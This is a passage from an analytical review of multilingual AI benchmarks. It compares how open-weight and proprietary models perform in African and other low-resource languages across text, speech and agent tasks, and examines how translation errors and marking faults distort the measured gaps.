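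All the open-weight models did better in English than in African languages, where larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Gemma-3-12B scored 43.4% in African languages and Gemma-3-27B scored 43.6%, and the two sizes of Qwen were also practically tied. But the largest open-weight model that Tonja and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which did well in African languages on translated exam questions, is about 25 times as large, so these results don't rule out that a very large open-weight model would have done much better.

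Gemini was less steady in Sesotho, where it scored 65.4%, against 87.6% on the same questions in English. Tonja and colleagues also gave the models two tests without pictures to check how well they understood the languages. Gemini lost 10.5 points on general knowledge and 13.4 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When a question comes with a picture, a model may sometimes be able to work out the answer from the picture and the name of the country, which the prompt included, without fully understanding the question.

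The open-weight models did far worse when they had to produce an answer themselves. On written questions about African life, Gemma-3-27B got 19.8% right in English but 6.9% in African languages. Gemini's score was not especially high, but it was about 38% in both. Gemma could clearly answer some questions only when they were asked in English.

The audio results are worse. In African languages, all four open-weight models that accept audio scored between 28% and 30%, barely better than guessing. Gemini scored 73.4%, 8 points lower than in English. The gap between Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B widened from 30 points in English to 44 in the African languages. It could hardly have widened much more, because Qwen's score was already close to chance.

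The two Qwen models failed at the first step, recognizing the speech. They correctly identified the African language being spoken only 2% to 4% of the time, and their transcriptions were mostly wrong. Without an accurate version of the question, they could not use any knowledge of Ugandan food to answer it.

Tonja and colleagues also asked spoken questions without answer options, but these scores are too erratic to be of much use. Gemini's score in African languages rose from 32.1% to 66.1% when the prompt named the country, while its score in English barely changed.

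### Is the gap wider in speech?

Tonja and colleagues tested only African languages and English. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared text and speech in languages from around the world, with over 200 in text and about 100 in speech. This table shows average accuracy on tasks such as identifying the language, classifying the topic and answering questions about a passage. The proprietary model is Gemini-2.0-Flash for both text and speech, and the open-weight models are Gemma-3-27B for text and Qwen2-Audio for speech.

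| Region | Gemma, text | Gemini, text | Gap, text | Qwen, speech | Gemini, speech | Gap, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 60.4 | 74.0 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 46.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 64.3 | 77.5 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| South Asia | 77.4 | 82.5 | 5.1 | 22.5 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| East Asia | 86.9 | 87.2 | 0.3 | 53.8 | 86.3 | 32.5 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 88.1 | 89.2 | 1.1 | 41.5 | 82.8 | 41.3 |
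| Eastern Europe | 85.3 | 86.9 | 1.6 | 34.0 | 87.0 | 53.0 |

In text, Gemini led Gemma by about 13 points in Africa and in the Americas and Oceania, where the languages are mostly indigenous, and by less than 2 points in Europe and East Asia. GPT-4o did slightly better than Gemini there, but Gemma was still within 3 points of GPT-4o. This matches the translated tests, where the gap widened only in languages with very little text.

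The figure for the Americas hides how poorly the models did on the text task that covers the most languages from the region. Most text tasks include only about five of these languages, two of them creoles, but the task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another includes 11, among them Otomi and Wixarika in Mexico. Gemma scored 46.1% on it, Gemini 46.8% and GPT-4o 49.1%, when guessing would get about 33%. There was almost no gap between open-weight and proprietary models because all three did badly, so an Otomi speaker would have gained very little by paying for a proprietary one.

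The speech gap was much wider in every region, but it did not follow the same pattern. It was 46 points in Africa and 53 in eastern Europe. The gap was smaller in Africa because Gemini scored only 64% there, compared with 87% in eastern Europe. The open-weight model did not serve Africans any better, since it failed to identify a single African language correctly.

Proprietary models also differed greatly. Beyene and colleagues measured transcription by the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added characters for every 100 in the correct text. In African languages, the rate was 18.0 for Gemini and 60.1 for GPT-4o's audio version, so paying for a proprietary model did not guarantee a usable transcript.

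The bigger problem with the speech comparison is that it includes only one open-weight model, Qwen2-Audio, which was a poor choice for African languages. Beyene and colleagues also tested specialist systems built for a single task. One of them, a downloadable language identifier from Meta, beat Gemini by more than 10 points on average across all the languages. A chain of downloadable models that turned speech into text and then classified it beat Gemini by more than 8 points on topics, and a similar approach beat it by more than 13 points on questions about a passage. Gemini was better at transcribing and translating speech. The 46-point gap therefore applies to general-purpose models that listen and answer by themselves, and is much weaker evidence about what someone could build from open components.

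### Newer open speech models

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, an automatic speech recognition system released in November 2025, made those open parts much better. Keren and colleagues report that it transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system could. Speakers of other languages can get a rough transcription by giving one version of the model a few recordings with matching text, without training it.

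*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 downloadable speech models on 39 African languages. Versions of Omnilingual took the first nine places, and the best had a median character error rate of 9%. The two versions of Qwen2-Audio had rates of 77% and 111%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of characters that nobody said. MMS, an older Meta model, had a rate of 16%, so a far better open transcriber than Qwen2-Audio was already available when Beyene and colleagues ran their test.

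Muchai and colleagues tested no proprietary models, but Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, compared Omnilingual with Gemini-3-Flash. They used the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words instead of characters, so it is usually higher. These are averages over 14 African languages, and lower is better:

| Model | Mostly read speech | Spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|
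| Sahara-v2 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Omnilingual, 7 billion parameters | 27.2 | 32.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (proprietary) | 36.8 | 32.1 |
| Omnilingual, 300 million parameters | 42.5 | 39.2 |

The larger Omnilingual model tied with Gemini on spontaneous speech and was almost 10 points better on the older recordings, which are mostly of people reading aloud. At least for transcription, then, the gap the earlier studies agreed on had disappeared by May 2026. The result may even slightly understate Omnilingual's accuracy, because Awobade and colleagues chose its faster versions. In the test by Muchai and colleagues, the slower version of the 7-billion-parameter model had a word error rate of 34%, compared with 39% for the faster one.

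Sahara-v2 did best, but it comes from Intron Health, where Awobade and colleagues work. They do not say whether others can download it, so its lead isn't clear evidence for either proprietary or open-weight models.

Gemini and Omnilingual tie on spontaneous speech overall, but the gap between them varies widely by language. In Hausa, Gemini's word error rate was 26.9 and Omnilingual's was 50.2, while in Tswana Omnilingual had the lower rate, 14.2 against 27.5. Both were at about 8 in Swahili. In Fulani, which is spoken across much of West Africa, neither is much use, with Omnilingual at 55.7 and Gemini at 72.9. On these figures, Gemini is the better choice for a Hausa voice service in northern Nigeria, and Omnilingual for a Tswana one in Botswana.

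Some of these scores are probably too good. Several models did better on spontaneous Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on the mostly read recordings, which is the opposite of what you would expect. Awobade and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on similar recordings or even the same ones. Muchai and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own test. This could favour either proprietary or open models, since Google doesn't disclose exactly what its models were trained on, and not every open developer does.

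Smaller groups have also started to release open speech models. *DONDO* (Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for 27 language varieties from six African countries, which anyone may adapt and use commercially. The multilingual versions have average word error rates of 10% to 13%. Their training data is mostly recordings of people reading religious texts, so they may do considerably worse on a noisy phone call about fertilizer.

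Hardware is much less of an obstacle here than for the best open-weight text models, because the largest Omnilingual model has under 8 billion parameters and would fit on a single chip. Keren and colleagues designed the smallest versions for low-power devices. These make more mistakes, but a clinic could run one without an internet connection.

Even the best of these models is unreliable for many purposes. A word error rate of 32% means about one mistake for every three words. A voice service needs to get the amount right when someone tells it to send 500 shillings, but on sentences that contain numbers, the word error rate was 27.2% for the larger Omnilingual model and 31.1% for Gemini.

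Most users want an answer as well as a transcript. To get one from open-weight models, they would need Omnilingual to transcribe the question and a text model to answer it. The text model would have to understand written Hausa or Twi, so users who spoke would face the same gap as those who typed, in addition to any transcription errors.

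## Results from multi-step tasks with software tools

The tests so far required one response at a time. An AI agent is a language model connected to software it can operate, such as a web browser or an email account. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it decides the task is finished. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) divides this work into four stages: understanding the request, planning, using the tools and writing up the result.

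A mistake at any step can make the whole task fail. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent shopping online. In English, it searched for the product, filtered the results by price and picked a suitable one. In Bengali, it made the right search but skipped the filter, so it picked an item outside the price limit and failed.

Small differences also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% of the time in another language, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. On a one-step task, the language gap is 2 points. On a 20-step task, the agent succeeds 81.8% of the time in English (0.99^20) and 54.4% of the time in the other language (0.97^20), a gap of 27.4 points. Real agents should do better than this because they can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but we still expect a wider language gap on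 long tasks than on exam questions.

### Phone tasks in eleven languages

The fullest comparison of open-weight and proprietary agents is Meta's *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026). It builds on an English test in which an agent operates a simulated phone containing a fictional owner's emails, contacts and calendar. The researchers used a language model to translate the test into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese, then ran seven agents on 640 tasks in each language.

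In one task, the agent had to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. Others involved finding information, adjusting to a change of plan or noticing that a request was ambiguous. A program checked whether the agent had made the right changes on the phone, and another language model checked the text it wrote. The agent had three tries at each task, and the table shows the percentage of tasks it solved at least once:

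| Model | English | Ten other languages | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus (proprietary) | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (proprietary) | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

The proprietary models lost 8.8 to 9.9 points outside English, and the open-weight ones lost 11.9 to 18.4. Claude led Kimi, the best open-weight model, by 16.2 points in English and 19.4 in the other languages, so the gap widened by 3.2 points. On these tasks, the choice of proprietary model mattered far more than any extra loss from using an open-weight model outside English, since 20 points separated Claude from Gemini both in English and in the other languages.

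In the averages that Caciolai and colleagues report, Kimi scores higher than Gemini both in English and in the other languages, although they write that it lags behind Gemini outside English. Its lead outside English is only 0.8 points, which is too small to mean much. The scores are also not fully comparable, because the two models ran in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Kimi scored near zero in the harness that the other six models used, so the researchers, who traced the problem to a technical incompatibility, ran it in a different one.

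Most users would run a task only once, so allowing three tries is generous. On a single try, Claude scored 14.0 points lower in the other languages than in English, and Kimi scored about 11 points lower. Claude's lead over Kimi therefore shrank from about 23 points in English to 20 in the other languages. Claude could still solve most of the tasks outside English, but less reliably. Gemini lost the least, at 7.7 points, as it did with three tries. This test therefore doesn't clearly show that proprietary models as a group lose less outside English than Kimi does.

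The averages also hide large differences between languages. Gemma and Gemini scored almost the same in English. In Indonesian, Gemma solved about 57% of the tasks and Gemini 54%, but in Hindi, Gemma solved only 42% and Gemini 50%. Compared with English, the gap therefore widened by about 9 points in Hindi and not at all in Indonesian. Kimi, a much larger model than Gemma, solved 52% of the tasks in Hindi, slightly more than Gemini.

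### Why agents fail more often outside English

Caciolai and colleagues used a language model to sort Claude's extra failures outside English by cause. They attributed 55% to Claude and the rest to flaws in the test (35% to bad translations and 10% to the grading). Human reviewers agreed with the language model's sorting in 128 of 140 cases.

In one task, the agent had to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone held two such contacts. In English, the singular made it clear that only one should be deleted, and the agent asked which one. Nouns in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to be marked as singular or plural, and in those languages the agent deleted both contacts. The researchers blamed the translation, but a real user could easily phrase a request the same way.

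As in the translated exams, bad translations affect every model, so they should inflate the language gaps more than the widening. But the researchers sorted only Claude's failures, and the shares could differ for Kimi or Gemma. Translation errors can also lower scores much more than this. When Kim and colleagues repaired another machine-translated test, scores rose by 11 to 33 points.

Agents still do worse outside English when the tasks are written in each language rather than translated. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,600 everyday computer tasks created separately in seven languages, with local names, documents and currencies. All nine models tested did best in English and worst in Chinese, and the top model solved only 49.2% of the tasks overall. The Chinese tasks may have been harder, however, because each language had its own set.

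In the phone test, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi handled numbers and categories about as well in other languages as in English. Nearly all their additional failures in other languages came from making the wrong number of changes on the phone, for example by not saving something, or from writing inadequate replies. The rule on the number of changes is strict enough that an agent fails if it deletes a faulty calendar entry and creates a correct one, even though the calendar ends up right.

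Outside English, all three models also used a larger share of their actions to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. Changes fell from 32.1% of actions in English to 29.9% in other languages for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi. The shifts are small, but Caciolai and colleagues reasonably take them as a sign that the agents understood the tasks less well and hesitated before acting. In Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, Claude sometimes searched for a name in one script when the phone stored it in another.

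*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan et al., 2026) tested five leading models in 23 languages and found a similar pattern. When planning shopping trips through a product catalogue, the models needed 1.1 to 1.7 times as many turns in low-resource languages as in English. Kuang and colleagues suggest this is because searches depend on exact wording, so the models had to keep rephrasing them. In a separate sample of failed tasks, misused tools and unproductive loops accounted for larger shares of the failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese.

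### Four sizes of Qwen

If agents fail because they understand a language poorly, a larger model might close the gap. Caciolai and colleagues tested this with four models from the older Qwen 3.5 family. The first number in each name is the total number of parameters in billions. Three of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number after the "A" shows how many billion. These are success rates on single tries:

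| Model | English | Ten other languages | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| 122B-A10B | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| 27B | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 397B-A17B | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 |

The largest model did better than the smallest in every language, but its gap between languages was wider in percentage points. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate rose from 3.0% to 9.2% in Hindi and from 17.8% to 31.6% in English.

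The increase is partly a result of the low scores, because a model that solves 18% of the tasks in English can't have a language gap of more than 18 points. The largest model solved 60% as many tasks in the other languages as in English, and the smallest solved 54% as many, so the gap relative to English was slightly smaller for the largest model. By either measure, a large gap remained even though the largest model was about eleven times the size of the smallest.

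The number of parameters a model uses for each token may matter more than the total. The 27B model uses all of its parameters for every token, and it did almost as well outside English as the 397B model. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which is cheap to run because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, had by far the largest language gap among the newer models in the main test.

### Websites in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic

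The main weakness of the phone test is its choice of languages. All ten have a lot of text online compared with Swahili or Khmer, and none is an indigenous African language. Caciolai and colleagues expect the gap to be widest in languages with fewer resources, but they haven't tested any.

Monjur and colleagues cover some of the missing ground. They built six working websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government services portal, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Each agent attempted 450 text-based tasks per language, and native speakers checked the translations. These are the success rates for six of the eight models:

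| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (proprietary) | 86.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (proprietary) | 85.3 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (proprietary) | 83.6 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.9 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 |

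GPT-6 Luna led GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model also made by OpenAI, by 19 points in English, 21 in Hindi, 23 in Bengali, 19 in Urdu and 38 in Amharic. The gap was about the same in the three South Asian languages as in English, but twice as large in Amharic. The translated exams showed the same pattern.

As before, how the gap changes outside English depends on which two models are compared. Gemini Flash-Lite lost so little in any language that its lead over GPT-OSS-20B was 9 points larger than in English even in Hindi, and 26 points larger in Amharic. Gemma scored 11 points lower than GPT-OSS-20B in English but 3 points higher in Amharic. Llama, the only model in the table small enough for an ordinary laptop, solved 41% of the tasks in English but only 6% in Amharic, so it would be practically useless as an agent for an Ethiopian user working in Amharic.

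The open-weight models tested here are much weaker than the best open-weight models available. They have at most 27 billion parameters and came out in 2024 and 2025, while the proprietary models are from 2026. The open-weight models were already at least 19 points behind in English, so most of the total gap is not due to language, except in Amharic. A test of Kimi in Amharic would be far more informative about what open-weight models can do.

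Success rates fell sharply when Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and an advertisement to each website. Gemini Flash-Lite dropped from around 80% to below 20% in every language, and GPT-OSS-20B completed about half as many tasks as before. Such interruptions are common on real websites, so an agent that solves 79% of the tasks in Amharic without them may be much less helpful in practice.

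BabelArena tests stronger models in other languages that have little text. Its low-resource group consists of Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Tamil, Telugu, Punjabi, Kazakh and Belarusian. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in high-resource languages, including English, and 44.8% in low-resource ones. All five models scored lower in the low-resource group, by between 5.7 and 9.5 percentage points. Translation quality was also slightly lower in that group, which may explain some of the difference. Kuang and colleagues do not separate open-weight from proprietary models, so these results are evidence only about the gap between languages.

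### Customer service and office work

Many organisations would use an agent with their own databases and rules, and the language these are written in also matters. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with another language model playing the customer. It compared English with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Chinese.

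In English, the open-weight Kimi-K2.5 completed 75% of the tasks, the proprietary GPT-5-mini 66% and the open-weight Qwen3-235B 45%. Their average was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language, but it fell to 51% when the company's rules, tools and database were also in that language. An agent that speaks Vietnamese to customers may therefore do well if its software is in English, but it is likely to make more mistakes if it has to read Vietnamese records.

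Kimi was still the best of the three when everything was in the local language, at 61%, but it had lost 14 points, compared with an average of about 10 for the other two. Its win shows that someone in Southeast Asia with access to Kimi could get better results than someone paying for a cheaper proprietary model. It does not show that open-weight agents match the best proprietary ones, because GPT-5-mini is a small model by OpenAI's standards.

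English results also predicted performance in other languages poorly on these tasks. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best category in English, with 59% of tasks completed, but its worst when everything was in another language, with 25% completed.

Office work can also mix several languages in one task, such as Korean instructions with Chinese log files and English manuals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, tested this with 67 tasks and four harnesses, giving partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 0.923, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 came second with 0.887. But Claude achieved its score in Claude Code, a harness made by its own developer. In the other three harnesses, GLM came out ahead:

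| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.923 | 0.855 |
| OpenClaw | 0.778 | 0.853 |
| Hermes | 0.805 | 0.823 |
| Codex | 0.698 | 0.887 |

Changing the harness moved Claude's score by up to 0.225, far more than the difference between the two models' best results. The harness may also have affected the phone test, where every model except Kimi ran in OpenClaw. On the office tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the version used in the phone test, scored 0.709 in OpenClaw and 0.800 in its best harness. Meta's results may therefore understate both Claude's ability and the gap between Claude and the open-weight models.

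The smaller open-weight models did well on the office tasks too. Qwen 3.6 27B, which could run on a single server chip, reached 0.801 in its best harness, level with Claude Opus 4.7. But each language had its own tasks, so these scores can't show how much the gap widens outside English. Apart from English, the languages were Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Russian, French, Spanish, German and, in a single task, Arabic. An open-weight agent looks like a realistic alternative to a proprietary one for an office in Hanoi, but there is no comparable evidence for an office in Addis Ababa that works in Amharic.

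## How far unequal comparisons and faulty tests distort the gap

In languages with little text, open-weight models usually trail proprietary ones by more than they do in English. In one case, the gap was over 40 points wider than in English. Some of this difference may come from how the models were compared or tested rather than from the models themselves. A study can compare an old open-weight model with a new proprietary one, a translator can change what a question means, and a marking program can reject a correct answer.

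A test fault that lowers every model's Zulu score equally doesn't change the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. A fault exaggerates how much the gap widens outside English only if it lowers open-weight models' scores more than proprietary models' scores, and does so by a larger margin in Zulu than in English.

### Old models against new ones

This table shows the best model of each kind in five of the studies. Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their proprietary models.

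| Study | Best proprietary model | Released | Best open-weight model | Released | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | Qwen3-32B, thinking | April 2025 | 32 |
| Han and colleagues | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 2026 | Gemma-3-27B | March 2025 | 27 |
| Tonja and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Pro | June 2025 | Gemma-3-27B | March 2025 | 27 |
| Moore and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | Kimi-K2 | July 2025 | about 1,000 |
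| Caciolai and colleagues | Claude 4.7 Opus | 2026 | Kimi 2.6 | 2026 | about 1,000 |

The first two comparisons are the most unequal. Three of the five proprietary models in *HealMed* are from 2026, while its general-purpose open-weight models are from 2024 and early 2025. One of the latter, DeepSeek-V3, is very large but came out in December 2024.

Luckily, *HealMed* also tested o4-mini, a proprietary model that OpenAI released in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3-32B. Both reason before they answer. The table shows o4-mini's lead in points, averaged over the same six sets of questions as before:

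| o4-mini's lead over | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 5.7 | 5.0 | 16.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.7 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 30.0 |

The gap between o4-mini and Qwen widens by 42 points in Zulu. With GPT-5.4, which is almost a year newer than o4-mini, it widens by 46 points, so the difference in age explains very little of the widening. o4-mini also did slightly better than GPT-5.4 overall in the nine languages, with 84.1% against 82.9%.

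The 42-point figure is still suspicious, because Qwen probably had trouble with the answer format in Zulu, as it did on some exam questions without its thinking mode. On a set of paired statements with only two possible answers, it scored 35.3% with thinking on and 55.3% with it off. The researchers also limited answers to 32 tokens, which would cut off any model that began with an explanation instead of a letter. In the other two rows, which are more believable, the gap widens by 11 and 20 points in Zulu and by 4 and 13 in Swahili.

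Comparing an open-weight model with its successor is another way to check how a model's age affects the gap. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Gemma-3-27B and its 2026 successor, Gemma-4-31B, on a shorter version of the MMLU-ProX exam questions. Gemini-3-Flash led Gemma 3 by 34.9 points in English and by an average of 42.7 in 28 other languages. It led Gemma 4 by 16.5 and 22.7. Using the older model roughly doubled the gap but hardly changed how much it widened outside English, by 7.8 points with Gemma 3 and 6.2 with Gemma 4.

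Model size is harder to adjust for because developers of proprietary models keep their parameter counts secret. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 15.6 points lower in mathematics in the low-resource languages than in English, and the 27-billion version scored 12.4 points lower. In science, both scored about 7.5 points lower. A larger open-weight model would probably narrow the gap somewhat, but the results for DeepSeek-V3 show that size alone doesn't close it. DeepSeek-V3 has 25 times as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and still fell further behind o4-mini in Swahili and Zulu.

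### Translation errors

To measure how much translation matters, *HealMed* tested the models on both the original machine translations and the experts' corrected versions. It then took the difference between the two scores and subtracted any change in English, where there was nothing to translate.

On the exam questions and paired statements, the corrections shifted scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These averages ignore direction, so a rise of 5 points and a fall of 5 points count as an average shift of 5. The corrections raised some scores and lowered others. A single Zulu score may therefore be off by several points, but the averages don't show that bad translation makes models look worse at Zulu than they are.

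Even these shifts may be mostly due to chance. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, where scores moved most, and 12.1% in German, where they moved less (though some of the German changes were to formatting). Each model answered each question once, at a setting that makes its replies vary, and some sets have only 75 questions. If a fifth of a model's answers to a 75-question set switched between right and wrong at random, its score would typically move by about 4 points without any change in the translation. Answers will switch more often when a model is guessing in Zulu than when it can answer reliably in German.

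Translation errors and careless marking distorted scores far more on MGSM, a popular test of 250 primary-school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French.

Some of the questions had changed meaning in translation. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the price, but in the German version every additional glass does. Another problem was to find how many girls were not in the girl scouts, and the German version left out the "not".

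The marking program also assumed English number formats. In French, a model may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2. Gemma-3-27B often answered Bengali questions in Bengali digits, which the program could not match to the expected answer, so it marked correct answers wrong. Fixing the marking alone raised Gemma's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%, and fixing the questions as well raised it to 91.2%.

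These are GPT-5's leads over Gemma-3-27B before and after the corrections. A negative number means that Gemma was ahead:

| Language | Original test | Corrected test | Widening, original | Widening, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.8 | −0.4 | – | – |
| French | −6.8 | 0.4 | −6.0 | 0.8 |
| Thai | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Telugu | 6.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swahili | 8.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
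| Bengali | 49.2 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 8.4 |

The original Bengali scores misleadingly made Gemma look incapable in a language with well over 200 million speakers. In French, the same kind of fault made the proprietary model look worse. But in Swahili and Telugu, at least three quarters of the widening of the gap remained after the corrections. On the corrected test, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model, was only 2.0 points behind GPT-5 in Swahili and 5.2 in Telugu.

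Peter and colleagues conclude that the language gap mostly disappears, at least for the strongest models. This holds for their test, but their method helps to produce the result. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to retranslate questions that most of the strong models had failed, then checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they tried again or reworded the English question. This procedure will catch a bad translation, but it could also replace a correct, difficult Telugu question with an easier one. It guarantees high scores for strong models but not for Gemma. The researchers also warn that the test is now very easy, and that harder ones might still reveal large gaps.

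Mistranslation also accounted for about a third of Claude's extra failures outside English in the phone tasks. Claude solved 74.5% of the translated tasks across the whole test at least once in three tries, and Caciolai and colleagues counted those translations as sound. After checking the rest, they estimated that no more than 6.4% of all translated tasks had a damaging translation error. That share is small, but Claude's entire language gap on the test was only 9.1 points.

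### Why a growing gap can hide progress

Even with flawless test questions, measuring the language gap in points can mislead. Suppose two models each keep 80% of their English score in other languages. If the first scores 20% in English, it scores 16% in other languages, a gap of 4 points. If the second scores 80% in English, it scores 64% in other languages, a gap of 16 points. The second model's gap is four times as large, although both models lose the same share of their English score.

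Bajpai and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. They ask a model each question ten times in English and ten times in each of the other languages. *S* is the share of correct answers in English, and *T* is the share in the other languages. If a model gets a question right in 6 of 10 tries in English and averages 3 of 10 in the other languages, *S* is 0.6 and *T* is 0.3.

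A model's average accuracy outside English depends on two things. One is how well it does elsewhere on questions of a given difficulty, written E[T | S = s]. The other is p(s), which describes how many of the questions are easy or hard for it in English:

average accuracy = ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] p(s) ds

When a model improves in English, more questions become easy for it. This shifts p(s) towards 1 and raises the average, even if the model carries over no more of its ability than before. The language gap can also change for this reason, because it is the average of s − E[T | S = s] over the same mix of questions.

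The new score removes p(s) and gives every level of difficulty the same weight:

score = 2 ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds

The factor of 2 gives a score of 1 to a model that does equally well in every language. Without it, such a model would score ∫₀¹ s ds = ½.

In practice, Bajpai and colleagues assume that E[T | S = s] is a straight line through zero, ms, and find the slope *m* that best fits the questions. Minimizing the sum of the squared errors, Σ(t − ms)², gives

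m = Σst / Σs²

and putting ms into the formula for the score gives 2 × m/2 = m. The score is therefore just the slope. A score of 0.77, or 77 out of 100, means that a question the model always gets right in English is one it gets right about 77% of the time elsewhere.

The smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3 show why this matters. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 on the new measure and the 1-billion one 58.4, but the larger model looks worse if we compare only the language gap on the exam questions, which was 6.4 points for it and 2.7 for the small one. The small model got only about 17% right in English, when guessing gets about 10%, so its score had little room to fall in other languages. A rough calculation that subtracts 10 points for guessing also favors the larger model, which kept about 82% of its English score, while the small one kept about 61%.

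The table gives each model's accuracy outside English, followed by its transfer score. The mathematics test is the corrected version of MGSM. The third test, ECLeKTic, consists of questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. It compares answers in that language with answers in 11 others, and the models are not allowed to search the web.

| Model | Mathematics | Exam questions | Facts |
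|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (proprietary) | 99.3 / 99.6 | 82.1 / 98.8 | 60.5 / 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (proprietary) | 90.4 / 97.3 | 76.7 / 89.3 | 45.2 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0 / 97.4 | 72.3 / 90.6 | 25.4 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.3 / 98.4 | 59.4 / 84.7 | 22.6 / 68.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3 / 95.3 | 39.4 / 77.2 | 19.8 / 63.8 |

Gemini transfers nearly all of its ability in mathematics and on the exam questions, and Gemma 4 is only 1 point less accurate in mathematics. Proprietary models do not consistently transfer more of their ability than open-weight ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, transfers about as much as Claude Opus 4.7 on the first two tests and more on the third.

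Gemini scored 38 points higher than Gemma 4 on the factual questions. Its lead was still 40 points when the question was in the language of the original article. Gemma mostly lacks the facts in any language, so improving its Hindi would not help much, though letting it search the web might.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer has improved greatly over time in mathematics and on the exam questions, but has stalled for facts. But their comparison by date is weak because all eight older models are open-weight, while eight of the twelve newer ones are proprietary. Some of the apparent progress could be the difference between the two kinds of model. Comparing versions of Gemma gives better evidence. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the score rose from 77.2 to 84.7 on the exam questions and from 63.8 to 68.6 on facts, though the rise on facts was small enough to be due to chance.

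The new measure shows how much of a model's ability carries over to other languages, but a user in Lagos cares more about whether the answer is right. It also averages over the 28 languages besides English in the exam questions. Most of these are well resourced, so a model can score high and still do terribly in Wolof.

The way researchers ask a question can matter more than any of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 96.8% in every language when Peter and colleagues gave it the corrected mathematics test. When Bajpai and colleagues gave it the same test, Haiku averaged 54.0% outside English and did no better in English. Those scores put it 44 points behind Gemma 4 at primary-school mathematics. Their prompt didn't ask for any working, so Haiku probably tried to answer at once.

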